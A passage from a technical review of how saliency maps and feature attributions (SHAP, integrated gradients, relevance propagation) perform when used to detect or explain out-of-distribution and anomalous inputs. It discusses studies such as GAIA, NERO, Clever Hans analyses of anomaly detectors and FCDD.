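| SmoothGrad Squared | 0.49, 0.55, 0.50 | 0.37, 0.43, −0.01 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81, 0.82, 0.80 | 0.51, 0.08, 0.25 |
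| PatternNet | 0.58, 0.53, 0.66 | −0.14, 0.25, 0.32 |

The maps often look alike, but most of the rankings are unrelated. The last four rows are the main exceptions. VarGrad and SmoothGrad Squared both compute gradients for many noisy copies of the image. VarGrad then takes the variance of those gradients, while SmoothGrad Squared takes the square of their average. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals during the backward pass, and PatternNet is designed to separate signal from noise. The maps from these two methods also changed little when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's upper layers with random weights, so some of their agreement may have little to do with what the networks learned.

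Some of the visual likeness comes from the input images. The baseline for integrated gradients was black here, so black background pixels received an attribution of exactly zero in every network, and the map took the shape of the garment. A viewer who sees the outline of a shoe may conclude that the network recognised a shoe, even if it can only output digit classes.

Users also can't rely on the unrelated rankings as a warning. The networks have different classes, so the maps explain different outputs. Two clothing networks trained from different random starting weights might also rank the pixels differently. In practice, the user has only one map and no matching network to compare it with. In a user study by the same researchers, people judged the models mainly by their predicted labels.

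The methods did better at exposing a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on birds that always appeared against sky and dogs that always appeared against bamboo. The network classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, and the heatmaps highlighted the background. A class attribution can reveal this kind of fault because the background raises the class score, but whatever makes an input novel may have no effect on that score.

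### Reviews from another domain

In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained classifiers based on BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether reviews were positive or negative, and tested each one on reviews from its own domain and two others. For a pantry-product review that began "Delicious and at a good price", the classifier trained on pantry reviews gave weight to "delicious", while two classifiers trained on music products relied on generic words such as "good". The music classifiers' explanations favoured the familiar parts of an unfamiliar review. This is reasonable for explaining the class, but it leaves out "delicious", the word that best shows the review is not about music.

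Chrysostomou and Aletras also measured how faithful the explanations were, using two metrics called comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability after the highest-ranked words are masked. Sufficiency reflects how much of that probability remains when the classifier receives only those words. They averaged each metric over the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and normalised it so that higher scores mean more faithful explanations.

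They expected both scores to be lower outside the training domain, but in many cases the scores were higher. For a classifier trained on Yelp reviews, the comprehensiveness of DeepLift, a method that compares each neuron's activation with a reference value, was 0.16 on Yelp and 0.21 and 0.23 on two sets of film reviews. A random ranking of the words scored 0.12, 0.17 and 0.19 on the same three sets. DeepLift therefore beat the random ranking by 0.04 on all three sets, and its apparent improvement on film reviews came entirely from predictions that were easier to disturb.

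Correcting for a random ranking can reverse a conclusion. The sufficiency of scaled attention, which multiplies the model's attention weights by their gradients, rose from 0.32 on Yelp to 0.45 on one of the film datasets. The random ranking's sufficiency rose from 0.23 to 0.41, so scaled attention's lead fell from 0.09 to 0.04. Such results led Chrysostomou and Aletras to recommend a random baseline for every out-of-domain test. The rise could come from less stable predictions or from shorter texts (the film dataset averages 17 words per text and Yelp 154), and both would also affect a random ranking.

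Some methods did no better than chance. When a classifier trained on musical instruments was applied to pantry products, a random ranking of words scored 0.27 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 for DeepLift and 0.22 for plain attention. Scaled attention scored 0.51 and was the only method that beat the random ranking in every test.

Integrated gradients ranked the words of a text similarly in matched and mismatched classifiers, unlike in the clothing experiment. The text classifiers shared a pretrained network and, within each group of datasets, the same labels, which may explain the difference. But stable rankings were not necessarily good. New classifiers that received only the top 2% of words in film reviews scored 59.7 out of 100 when integrated gradients chose the words and 87.9 when scaled attention did.

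### Detectors built from explanations

*GAIA* (2023) presents two detectors based on the gradients behind heatmaps. A layer of an image network contains many channels, each a grid of activations that responds to one learned pattern. GAIA-Z uses the observation that familiar images produce many derivatives of exactly zero in these grids and novel images produce few:

1. Take the derivative of the predicted class's score with respect to every activation in a channel.
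2. Record the share of these derivatives that are not zero.
3. Square the shares for all channels and layers, add them up and take the square root.

GAIA-A uses average gradients instead. Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, weights each channel by its average gradient, and these averages tend to be more extreme for novel images. The calculation has four steps:

1. Add up the log-probabilities of all classes and average the gradient of this sum over the network's last feature map. Call the result b.
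2. For each earlier channel k, average the gradient of the last feature map with respect to that channel. Call the result aₖ.
3. Compute |aₖ| / √|b|, because the two averages respond to novelty in opposite directions.
4. Combine the values for all channels as in GAIA-Z.

The table gives the average FPR95 (in percent) over five OOD datasets for each CIFAR collection and over four for ImageNet. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

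| Training data | Softmax | Energy | Best competitor | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.6 | 39.8 | 26.4 | 3.3 | 12.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 74.5 | 29.1 | 69.0 |
| ImageNet | 77.0 | 71.0 | 32.2 | 52.9 | 37.4 |

The gains on CIFAR are large, but they don't hold for every network. With a different network trained on CIFAR-100, GAIA-Z accepted 87% of images from one OOD dataset as in-distribution, compared with 77% for softmax confidence. *GAIA* also gives a theoretical argument that an activation whose derivative is zero throughout must receive zero attribution. This connects the gradients to messy heatmaps but does not explain why novel images produce fewer zeros.

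GAIA-A works best when it differs from the explanation a user would see. A version that used only the predicted class, as a Grad-CAM heatmap does, had an FPR95 of 71% on ImageNet, no better than energy. Including all classes and dividing the two averages lowered this to 37%.

In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) use the size of an explanation to detect incorrect predictions and out-of-distribution inputs. Their system, VERIX+, explains a prediction by looking for a set of pixels that guarantees it. If these pixels keep their values, the predicted class stays the same even if any or all of the other pixels change by up to ε each. VERIX+ tests groups of pixels with a verification tool and discards those it can prove irrelevant until it can discard no more, although a different, smaller set might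 exist.

In one experiment, a digit classifier received 300 digits, 300 CIFAR-10 photographs and 300 traffic signs, all greyscale and the same size. Explanation size separated the digits from the photographs with an AUROC of 93% and from the traffic signs with 98%, both better than softmax confidence. This is an easy test, since neither photographs nor traffic signs look much like digits. The method is also slow, taking about 42 seconds to explain the classification of one 784-pixel digit.

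A large explanation is a sign of a fragile prediction, and novelty is only one cause of fragility. In another digit network, Wu and colleagues found that explanations averaged 177 pixels for correctly classified digits and 399 for misclassified ones. For digits that an attacker had altered, the average was 466 pixels even when the network still classified them correctly. A doctor therefore cannot tell from the size alone whether an input is novel, misclassified or altered by an attacker.

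Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues (2025), in *NERO*, apply layer-wise relevance propagation but stop at the last hidden layer. The relevance of neuron j is

rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) ŷₖ

where aⱼ is the neuron's activation, wⱼₖ is its weight for class k and ŷₖ is the network's output for that class. The sum over i includes the bias, a constant that the network adds to each class score. NERO averages the relevance vectors of each training class and measures a new image's distance to the nearest average. It then adds a term for the relevance of the bias and multiplies the total by the activity of the least relevant neurons.

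If ŷₖ were the logit, it would cancel the denominator, so relevance would be the activation times a fixed number, and the bias would have the same relevance for every image. Chhetri and colleagues found the bias term useful for detection, so their ŷₖ must be something else, such as a probability. Even so, NERO computes relevance from activations and fixed weights, which other detectors can also use, so it rearranges existing information without adding any.

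NERO was tested on endoscopy images, with three healthy landmarks of the digestive tract as the familiar classes and five other classes as novel. Its FPR95 was 28.8% with a convolutional network and 19.0% with a transformer, the lowest of 11 methods in both cases. But Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC with the transformer, 94.5% against NERO's 92.7%.

### Why the results are compatible

A heatmap mainly shows where the evidence lies, but these detectors make little use of location. Shuffling the derivatives within each channel would leave both GAIA scores unchanged, because counts and averages do not depend on order. The size of a verified explanation is the number of pixels it contains, regardless of where they are. The convolutional version of NERO starts from features that the network has already averaged over the whole image.

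Displaying a heatmap also removes information that a detector can use. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map to a fixed range before measuring visual similarity, as display software commonly does, and this hides the overall size of the gradients. On a screen with 255 steps of brightness, a value one-thousandth of the maximum also looks the same as zero, but GAIA-Z puts the two in opposite categories. A statistic can therefore differ reliably between familiar and novel images even if nobody can see a difference in the maps.

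Some differences appear only across many inputs. *Explanation Shift* (2023) gives an example in which the correlation between two features rises from 0 to 0.2 while each feature's own distribution stays the same. Tests on the separate features cannot detect this change, but tests on the distribution of their SHAP values can. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) confirms that such monitoring is useful but leaves open whether it would work for images or language. This monitoring can show that a population has changed, but it does not identify which inputs are unusual.

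In a large study of chest X-rays, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on images from one American hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. To test directly where the evidence was located, they divided the share of the heatmap that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. A value of 1 means that the heatmap is no more concentrated on the chest than on the rest of the image.

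The heatmaps changed between hospitals. For the convolutional network, the maps for five of six findings were less concentrated on the chest at Stanford, while the transformer's maps became more concentrated overall. But concentration was a poor predictor of whether a positive finding was correct. At the original hospital, it separated correct from incorrect findings with an AUROC of 0.48 for the convolutional network and 0.52 for the transformer, compared with 0.65 and 0.66 for the model's margin over its decision threshold. Adding concentration to an error detector based on confidence never raised its AUROC by more than about 0.01.

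In Hanoi, it made the convolutional network's error detector worse. At the original hospital, predictions with more concentrated maps had been wrong slightly more often than others made with the same confidence, but in Hanoi they were right more often. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of this reversal to a different mix of findings. They also point out that a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence of disease, which lies in the chest as real evidence does. They tested how well the detector caught errors, not novel inputs, and a novelty detector may rightly flag an X-ray that the classifier reads correctly. Still, the result is strong evidence against treating a sensible-looking heatmap as reassurance at a new hospital.

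### Transformers and language models

NERO performed well on one transformer, but *GAIA* reports poorer results for its own method on vision transformers. The paper suggests that the way these models handle position makes attribution harder.

Newer explanations use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few learned features. Researchers can label each feature with a concept. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used a vision-language model to judge whether a vision transformer's most active concepts matched the image. The concepts matched familiar images better than images with new classes or changed conditions, especially in later layers. This suggests that some explanations do look wrong on novel inputs.

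A mismatch could come from the classifier or from the explanation method. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that sparse autoencoders and similar tools generally become less faithful on OOD inputs. They learn the directions in which activations vary on familiar data, but activations on novel inputs can vary in other directions. If the explanation for a picture of a boat includes the concept "dog," the classifier may have responded to something doglike, or the autoencoder may have no feature that better fits the unfamiliar activation.

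These experiments are harder to run on language models because, as *AP-OOD* (2026) notes, a model that generates text usually has no classification head. If a news summariser receives a recipe, there is no single class score to explain. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, instead predicted whether a language model's answers would be correct, in tasks such as recalling facts and following instructions. On unfamiliar inputs, internal features that play a causal role in the model's behaviour predicted correctness better than features chosen without regard to causation. As with the X-rays, the aim was to predict errors rather than detect unfamiliar inputs, but here the internal evidence remained useful after the distribution shifted.

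### Detecting by explanation and explaining a detection

Each of these detectors computes a novelty score of the form s(x) = T(E(x)), where E(x) is an explanation of the class prediction, or the gradients used to compute one, and T reduces it to a number. Detection by counterfactual distance has the same form. A good AUROC shows that s(x) differs between familiar and novel inputs, but not that E(x) explains why a particular input scored high.

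Suppose GAIA-Z flags the photograph with purple ink. It does so because too few derivatives in the hidden layers are zero, regardless of what the heatmap for "benign" highlights. That explanation would be faithful, but the doctor could not learn from it that the ink should be wiped off.

Chhetri and colleagues support their claim that NERO is explainable with relevance maps for two pairs of familiar and novel classes, using the four channels most relevant to the familiar class. The maps are focused for familiar images and fainter and more diffuse for novel ones, which illustrates that relevance changes. They do not show how much any region of the image contributed to NERO's score, because the score also depends on hundreds of other neurons, the bias term and the activity of the least relevant neurons.

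Tracing the flag back to the ink would require attributing the whole score T(E(x)) to the input, which not every method can do. GAIA-Z's score depends on the number of non-zero derivatives, which stays constant under most tiny changes to a pixel and then jumps, so the score's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Integrated gradients would add up those zeros and miss the jumps. The size of a verified explanation is also a whole number, so it causes the same problem. LIME and Shapley values could detect the jumps because they change the input in larger steps, but those steps can themselves make the image novel.

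## Attributions of the novelty score tested against a known cause

To learn why the system flagged a photograph, the doctor needs an attribution of the novelty score itself. Several groups have computed such attributions for inputs that were unusual for a known reason, such as a scratch that someone had outlined or a sensor that a technician had found faulty. A good attribution should highlight the scratch or the sensor. If it doesn't, the detector may have reacted to something else, or the attribution may be wrong.

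### Three detectors in one form

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) rewrote detectors with very different designs as neural networks with up to three stages: feature extraction, distances and pooling. They did this so that they could use one attribution procedure for all the detectors and compare the heatmaps.

The density detector places a small bell curve on every training image xⱼ and adds the curves up. Apart from a constant and a scaling factor, its novelty score is

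s(x) = −(1/γ) log Σⱼ exp(−γ‖x − xⱼ‖²)

The distance stage computes the squared distance from x to every training image. The pooling stage combines these distances into a soft minimum, which is close to the smallest distance when γ is large. The autoencoder has only a distance stage, which computes the squared distance from x to its reconstruction r(x), s(x) = ‖x − r(x)‖². The deep one-class detector converts the image into features φ(x), chosen so that normal images have features near zero, and then computes their squared distance from zero, s(x) = ‖φ(x)‖².

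The attribution follows layer-wise relevance propagation, working backwards from the score:

1. **Pooling.** Each training image receives the share exp(−γdⱼ) / Σₖ exp(−γdₖ), where dⱼ is its squared distance from x. With two training images at squared distances 1 and 4 and γ = 1, the nearer one receives 95%.
2. **Distances.** Each pixel (or feature) receives relevance in proportion to its squared difference from the training image, the reconstruction or zero.
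3. **Features.** In the deep detector, relevance continues back through the network's layers to the pixels.

For the autoencoder, the procedure has only the second step, so the heatmap is the squared reconstruction error at each pixel. This treats r(x) as a constant, although the reconstruction depends on every pixel of x.

### Heatmaps against annotated pixels

Kauffmann and colleagues tested the detectors on two collections. MNIST-C contains handwritten digits with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, stripes or a dotted line. The known corruption process determines which pixels are anomalous. MVTec contains photographs of 15 categories of products and materials, with an outline of every defect.

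The researchers were looking for detectors that are right for the wrong reasons. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching people's gestures. They defined

Clever Hans score = detection AUROC − cosine similarity

Cosine similarity compares the heatmap with the annotation, pixel by pixel. It is 1 if the two are proportional and 0 if they don't overlap. When both terms are expressed as percentages, a score near 100 means the detector separates normal from anomalous images almost perfectly, but its heatmap highlights the wrong pixels.

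The table shows some of the highest scores. The cosine similarity in the last column is the detection AUROC minus the Clever Hans score.

| Detector | Category | Detection AUROC | Clever Hans score | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Wood | 94.7 | 62.6 | 32.1 |
| Density | Zipper | 61.4 | 53.7 | 7.7 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 69.1 | 25.9 |
| Autoencoder | Grid | 74.6 | 66.4 | 8.2 |
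| Deep one-class | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 76.0 | 20.4 |
| Deep one-class | Stripe on a digit | 100.0 | 59.7 | 40.3 |

The individual heatmaps look wrong in different ways. On a piece of wood with small holes, the density heatmap mostly highlights the grain. On a bottle with a large contamination at its centre, the autoencoder heatmap highlights fine details near the rim. On an open zipper, the deep detector's heatmap follows the border between the fabric and the white background.

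The Clever Hans scores are harder to interpret, because a detector can score badly without being right for the wrong reasons. A detector with an AUROC of 50%, which is no better than chance, and a heatmap unrelated to the defect would have a score close to 50. The density detector for zippers is only slightly better than chance, yet zippers are among its three worst categories.

Cosine similarity can also give two very different heatmaps the same score. Suppose a defect covers a tenth of an image. A uniform heatmap then has a cosine similarity of √0.1, or 0.32, and so does a heatmap that lies entirely inside the defect but covers only a tenth of it. The second could be a perfect explanation of a detector that detects a scratch from its edge alone. The value of 32.1 for wood is compatible with both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at the heatmaps themselves.

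### Why the density detector highlights wood grain

Kauffmann and colleagues trace the density heatmaps to the detector's own mathematics. In images with many pixels, the distances from x to different training images become similar relative to their size. Write each squared distance as the average, d̄, plus a deviation eⱼ:

s(x) = d̄ − (1/γ) log Σⱼ exp(−γeⱼ)

If every γeⱼ is small, exp(−γeⱼ) is approximately 1 − γeⱼ. The deviations add up to zero by definition, so with N training images the sum is approximately N:

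s(x) ≈ d̄ − (log N)/γ

The average squared distance d̄ equals ‖x − μ‖² plus a constant, where μ is the mean of the training images. The detector therefore ranks images almost entirely by their distance from this average image. The average of many pieces of wood is an almost even brown, and the dark grain of any one piece differs greatly from it. A few small holes change far fewer pixels than the grain does.

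The approximation depends on both γ and the number of pixels. With γ = 0.01, two training images at squared distances 100 and 102 from x receive shares of 50.5% and 49.5%, and the detector behaves as described. With γ = 5, the nearer image receives more than 99.99%, so the detector compares x with its closest match instead. Kauffmann and colleagues chose the γ that best fitted held-out normal images, and their heatmaps look like the first case.

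The same formula shows that part of the mismatch comes from the attribution rule. When all training images have equal shares, a pixel's relevance is its average squared difference from the same pixel in the training images. If a pixel is white in half of the training digits and black in the others, its relevance is 0.5 whether the new image is black or white there. A speck of brightness 0.7 in a corner that was always black gets only 0.49. The ordinary pixel ranks higher than the speck, even though it adds the same 0.5 to every image's score and so can't explain why this image scored higher than others. Subtracting the average heatmap of familiar images would remove such contributions, leaving 0 for the ordinary pixel and 0.49 for the speck.

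### The wrong feature or the wrong explanation

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the detectors are at fault because of their structure, rather than because of accidental patterns in the data. The best evidence is that one family of attribution rules, applied to the same images, gave different errors for each detector. The errors also fit the detectors' designs. The density detector compares images with the mean, and the deep detector uses features from a network trained for another task, which may have discarded the information that a defect would change. Averaging the three standardised scores reduced the mismatch. The deep detector alone still had a higher AUROC than the averaged score, but also a higher Clever Hans score.

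The bottle is a weaker case. The autoencoder's score is the sum of the squared errors in the heatmap, so the heatmap accurately shows the last step of the calculation, but not which input pixels caused those errors. The contamination at the centre could have disturbed the compressed representation and so spoiled the reconstruction of the rim, an effect of the kind Takeishi and Kawahara warned about. The heatmap would then highlight the rim even though the detector was responding to the contamination.

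A detector that works correctly can fail a known-cause test for the same kind of reason. Suppose the second of the two thermometers is broken, so the annotation marks only that one. The detector flags (2, 0) because the readings disagree, as it should. But integrated gradients with the mean as baseline assigns all 21.05 points of the score to the first thermometer. The cosine similarity between attribution and annotation is therefore 0, and the detector would appear to be a Clever Hans that flags the right input for the wrong reason.

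Attributing the deep detector's score requires approximations through many layers, and the study has no separate check on whether the result is faithful. One check would be to change the border of the zipper's fabric and see whether the score falls.

### A prediction about image resizing

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024), a later study by the same group, includes a check of this kind. It examined a simple detector that measures the pixel-by-pixel distance from a photograph to its nearest neighbours in the training set. The detector performed surprisingly well on five MVTec categories, scoring above 0.9 in each on F1, which combines precision and the share of defects found.

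The pixel heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects, but a noticeable part of the relevance fell on the background. To find out where it came from, the researchers inserted a step that converts the image into spatial frequencies and back. This step leaves the score unchanged but lets them attribute relevance to frequencies instead of pixels, from low (smooth gradients) to high (fine texture). Much of the background relevance came from high frequencies.

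If the detector depends on high frequencies, removing them should change its decisions. The researchers replaced a crude method of shrinking the photographs with one that smooths them first. This improved the pictures by ordinary standards, but the detector's F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defective products it missed rose from 4% to 26%. The distance measure also affected the results as the explanation would suggest. Absolute differences, which give small background differences more weight than squares do, made the drop in performance worse, while fourth powers, which give them less weight, made the detector more robust.

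This is stronger evidence for the detector reading than a mismatch with an annotation, because the attribution led to a correct prediction about new images. It supports a general claim about frequencies rather than any single heatmap. The threshold may also explain part of the loss. Smoothing generally lowered the anomaly scores, so defective products could fall below a threshold set on unsmoothed images even if they still scored higher than normal ones.

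Kauffmann and colleagues found related problems in pretrained networks, whose features many detectors use to measure distance. CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, treats two photographs of garbage trucks as similar, and an explanation of that similarity highlighted a logo in the corner of both. Inserting a logo into every test photograph of a truck cut the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%. A novelty detector that measures distance in the same feature space could likewise count a strange truck as familiar because of a logo in the photograph.

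### One detector, several attributions

The other way to separate the two readings is to keep the detector fixed and vary the attribution. Tritscher, Krause and Hotho (2023) did this for two detectors in their review of the field, *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection*.

One detector scores photographs of wire mesh, a category in the MVTec dataset. It uses two networks, a pretrained "teacher" and a "student" trained to imitate it on 264 normal photographs. Their outputs differ where the mesh looks unfamiliar, and the novelty score is the average difference over the image. The other detector is an autoencoder trained on 32,337 normal records from a simulated company's accounts. It scored 86 records of staged fraud, in which auditing experts had marked the suspicious features.

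Tritscher and colleagues deliberately chose accurate detectors and avoided those in which Kauffmann and colleagues had found Clever Hans effects. High accuracy alone would not show that a detector used the right features. The evidence is better for the mesh detector, because its own map of disagreements locates the defects accurately before any attribution method is applied. When an attribution of its score misses the defects, the error is more likely to be in the attribution than in the detector.

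The table gives the localisation AUROC in percent, which is the probability that a feature marked as anomalous receives more relevance than an unmarked one. The "optimised" reference uses Takeishi and Kawahara's method of searching near the input for values that lower the novelty score.

| Attribution | Fraud records | Wire mesh |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 22.7 | 50.2 |
| LIME | 75.7 | 56.6 |
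| SHAP, mean as reference | 74.4 | 64.5 |
| SHAP, optimised reference | 88.6 | 57.7 |
| Integrated gradients, mean as reference | 78.8 | 64.1 |
| Integrated gradients, nearest normal example | 54.9 | 70.5 |
| Integrated gradients, optimised reference | 90.8 | 96.2 |
| Gradient × input | 88.1 | 76.5 |

With the same detector and photographs, integrated gradients scores anywhere from 64.1% to 96.2% on the mesh, depending only on the reference. Someone who tried only the mean as the reference might have concluded that the detector ignored the bent wires. The nearest normal example, a natural choice of reference, did only moderately well on the mesh and badly on the fraud records. The absolute numbers for the fraud records need some caution, because random relevance should average 50% and here it averaged 22.7%.

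A cosine similarity of about a third need not mean that an explanation points to the wrong place. Integrated gradients with the optimised reference, which gave the best result, ranked the marked pixels almost perfectly, but its cosine similarity was only 34.5%. The density detector had a similar score on wood, 32.1%, though the two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the studies computed the heatmaps differently.

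A localisation AUROC of 96.2% does not make the explanation good in every respect. The optimised reference is supposed to show a normal version of the input, but for the mesh it looked identical to the original photograph and still showed the bent wires. The search had made only tiny changes near the defects, which were enough for the detector to score the image as normal. Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between the input and its reference, so pixels that the search left unchanged received no relevance, and the map was concentrated where the changes were. The map is useful for finding where the detector is sensitive, but it does not show what the detector would treat as straight wire.

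Small details of an attribution rule can matter as much as the reference. On the fraud records, layer-wise relevance propagation scored 65.3% when Tritscher and colleagues treated the input as constant in the autoencoder's final comparison, and 88.0% when they didn't. They present the lower-scoring version as the rule of Kauffmann and colleagues, but Kauffmann's paper treats the reconstruction as constant and lets the input vary. The lower score may therefore not be evidence against the original heatmaps.

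For the earlier thermometer autoencoder, which turns (2, 0) into (1, 1), the attributions depend heavily on whether the reconstruction, the input or neither is held constant. Holding the reconstruction constant gives each thermometer its own squared error, 1 and 1. Letting both vary and multiplying the gradient by the input gives 4 and 0. Holding the input constant gives 0 and 0, because any small change in the reconstruction that moves it closer to one reading moves it away from the other by the same amount.

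A more basic limit is that these scores measure whether a method finds the known cause, which it can do without being faithful to the detector. The review describes COIN, which explains an anomaly without consulting the detector. COIN finds normal examples close to the anomaly, fits a linear boundary between them and the anomaly, and derives each feature's relevance from the boundary's weights. It might identify the suspicious feature in every fraud record and so get a perfect score, but it would give the same explanations for a detector that had flagged those records for a different reason.

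### Faulty equipment

Records from machines allow a similar test, with a technician's diagnosis in place of an outline. Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, used two real failures. In a small aircraft, the fuel pump partly failed in flight, and the fuel pressure, usually 50 to 80 psi, rose to between 80 and 120 psi. In an office building, a ventilation unit's temperature sensor failed intermittently, which left the unit's hot-water valve fully open and its airflow too high.

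Technicians marked the readings relevant to each fault. If they marked n readings, the correct attribution assigns 1/n to each of them and zero to every other reading. The attribution error is the absolute difference between the actual attribution and this target, averaged over all D readings. Sipple and Youssef compared SHAP and LIME with their own method, which uses integrated gradients from the nearest of a varied set of normal examples. For comparison, the last two columns give the errors that follow from the definition for two reference cases: 1/D for an attribution of zero to every reading, and 2/D for one that places all its weight on irrelevant readings.

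| Data | Readings | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME | All zeros | All blame misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 16 | 6.0% | 7.4% | 12.8% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| Ventilation | 12 | 7.5% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 8.3% | 16.7% |

Integrated gradients had significantly lower errors than SHAP and LIME, but it was only slightly better than assigning no blame to any reading, and the other two were worse than that. This is partly because the error measure penalises attributions on the wrong scale as well as those in the wrong order. LIME's 12.8% error for the aircraft is higher than the error from putting all the blame on irrelevant readings, which is possible only if its attributions include negative values or add up to more than 1. LIME's regression coefficients can do either, so it could have ranked fuel pressure first in every case and still scored poorly.

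The technicians' labels can also differ from the readings that determine the detector's score. The labels list the readings that help to diagnose the fault, but a detector can recognise the fault from just one of them. An attribution that correctly leaves out the others then has a higher error when measured against the labels.

### Patients divided by a single feature

Human labels are unnecessary if the researchers create the novelty themselves. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, propose such a test for patient records:

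1. Divide the patients into two groups using one feature, such as heart rate.
2. Train a detector on one group only.
3. Use the detector to score the patients in the other group.
4. Apply SHAP to each score and add up the importance it gives to heart rate.

Heart rate defines the difference between the groups, so a good combination of detector and attribution method should give it high importance. Zadorozhny and colleagues applied their other guidelines to 56 features of intensive-care patients in Amsterdam, but report no results for this test. For SHAP they report only computing times. Computing novelty scores and their SHAP values was almost 30 times faster with an autoencoder or a linear model than with the other detectors.

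The test would still not show whether a wrong attribution comes from the detector or the explainer, and correlated features add another difficulty. Suppose a detector learns only from days on which the first thermometer reads below 1 and then receives (2, 1.8). The first reading is the known cause, because the researchers divided the days by it. But the second reading is also higher than almost anything in the training data, so a detector may reasonably respond to both. An attribution that divides importance evenly between them could be completely faithful to the detector and would still get only half the possible score. Zadorozhny and colleagues acknowledge that importance can spread across correlated features.

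In their other experiments, the cause is not among the features. They tested whether detectors trained on patients who met the study's criteria would flag patients on a ventilator. No feature directly records ventilation, so the detectors had to rely on the rest of the record. An attribution can identify the blood gases or breathing rate that led to the flag, but not the ventilator itself. The same holds for the Covid-19 patients in the study, whom the best detector separated from ordinary patients with an AUROC above 90%.

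Zadorozhny and colleagues also suggest showing clinicians the most novel patients along with the features that SHAP ranks highest. Clinicians can judge whether those features make clinical sense, but they can't tell from this whether the detector used them. If the detector relied on a recording error, it would look worse to clinicians the more faithfully SHAP explained it.

### Detectors that produce their own heatmaps

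Some researchers avoid separate attribution methods by building the heatmap into the detector. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, present a network called FCDD whose output is a coarse grid φ(x) rather than a single number. Each cell of the grid depends only on a limited patch of the image. The network converts each cell's value φᵤ(x) into a non-negative amount, and the novelty score is the total:

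s(x) = Σᵤ (√(φᵤ(x)² + 1) − 1)

Training lowers this total for normal images and raises it for examples of anomalies. For MVTec, Liznerski and colleagues made artificial anomalies by scattering coloured blobs over normal photographs. The grid of amounts is the heatmap. For display, they enlarge it to the size of the photograph by spreading each cell's amount over its patch, with most of it at the centre.

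FCDD avoids two problems of the earlier methods. Its heatmap adds up to the score without a baseline, and a cell can't receive credit for something outside its patch, as the bottle's rim might have. It is still uncertain which part of the patch mattered, though FCDD assumes it was the centre.

On MVTec, FCDD's heatmaps had an average localisation AUROC of 92%, compared with 82% and 86% for two autoencoders. An AUROC of 92% means that a typical defect pixel scores higher than 92% of the normal pixels and lower than the other 8%. If the defect covers 1% of the photograph, that 8% covers almost eight times the defect's area, so an inspector looking at the brightest part of the map might see mostly undamaged material.

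The localisation score also depends on choices that have little or nothing to do with what the detector uses. Changing only the amount of smoothing in the enlargement raised it from 86% to 92%, although this step happens after the network has computed its score. In another set of networks, larger patches lowered it from 88% to 75%. On CIFAR-10, larger patches made the heatmaps blurrier but barely affected detection: the AUROC was 93.3% with the smallest patch and 92.4% with the largest.

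The figures in the same comparison cast some doubt on the earlier conclusion about bottles. The reconstruction errors of the two autoencoders in that comparison located bottle defects with AUROCs of 86% and 93%. Kauffmann and colleagues used the same kind of heatmap and found a cosine similarity of 25.9% for bottles. Their autoencoder was different and may have been worse, but part of the gap probably comes from the different measure.

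When Liznerski and colleagues added three to eight outlined defects per category to the training data, the average localisation AUROC rose to 96%. This improved the detector itself, because the outlines taught it to respond to the damaged pixels and it still computes its score by summing the heatmap.

Hornauer and Belagiannis (2023), in *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep an existing classifier unchanged and train a second network, a decoder, to draw a heatmap from the classifier's features and predicted class. The decoder learns to produce a blank map for in-distribution images and a strong response for out-of-distribution ones. The map is used both to detect novel inputs and to mark the novel regions. They report that it mostly detected novel inputs better than earlier methods for fixed classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

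Good detection is not evidence that the map marks the right regions. A decoder that marked the whole map for every novel image and nothing for every familiar one would detect novelty perfectly without locating it. The classifier's features can also combine information from distant parts of the image, so a region of the map can be bright because of something elsewhere in the image. FCDD prevents this, except within a patch, because each value in its map depends only on a limited patch of the image.

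That restriction lets us interpret at least one mismatch with some confidence. Liznerski and colleagues trained FCDD to treat photographs of horses as anomalous and other photographs as normal. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection have a watermark in the lower left corner. In several of these, the heatmap was brightest over the watermark and faint over the horse. In others, it highlighted fences and the bars that horses were jumping over. These heatmaps would score badly against an outline of the horse. But the amounts in the corner are part of the novelty score and come from patches around the watermark, so the detector had probably learned the wrong feature. Scoring the photographs again with the watermark edited out would settle whether it had.

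## Counterfactuals generated for novelty decisions

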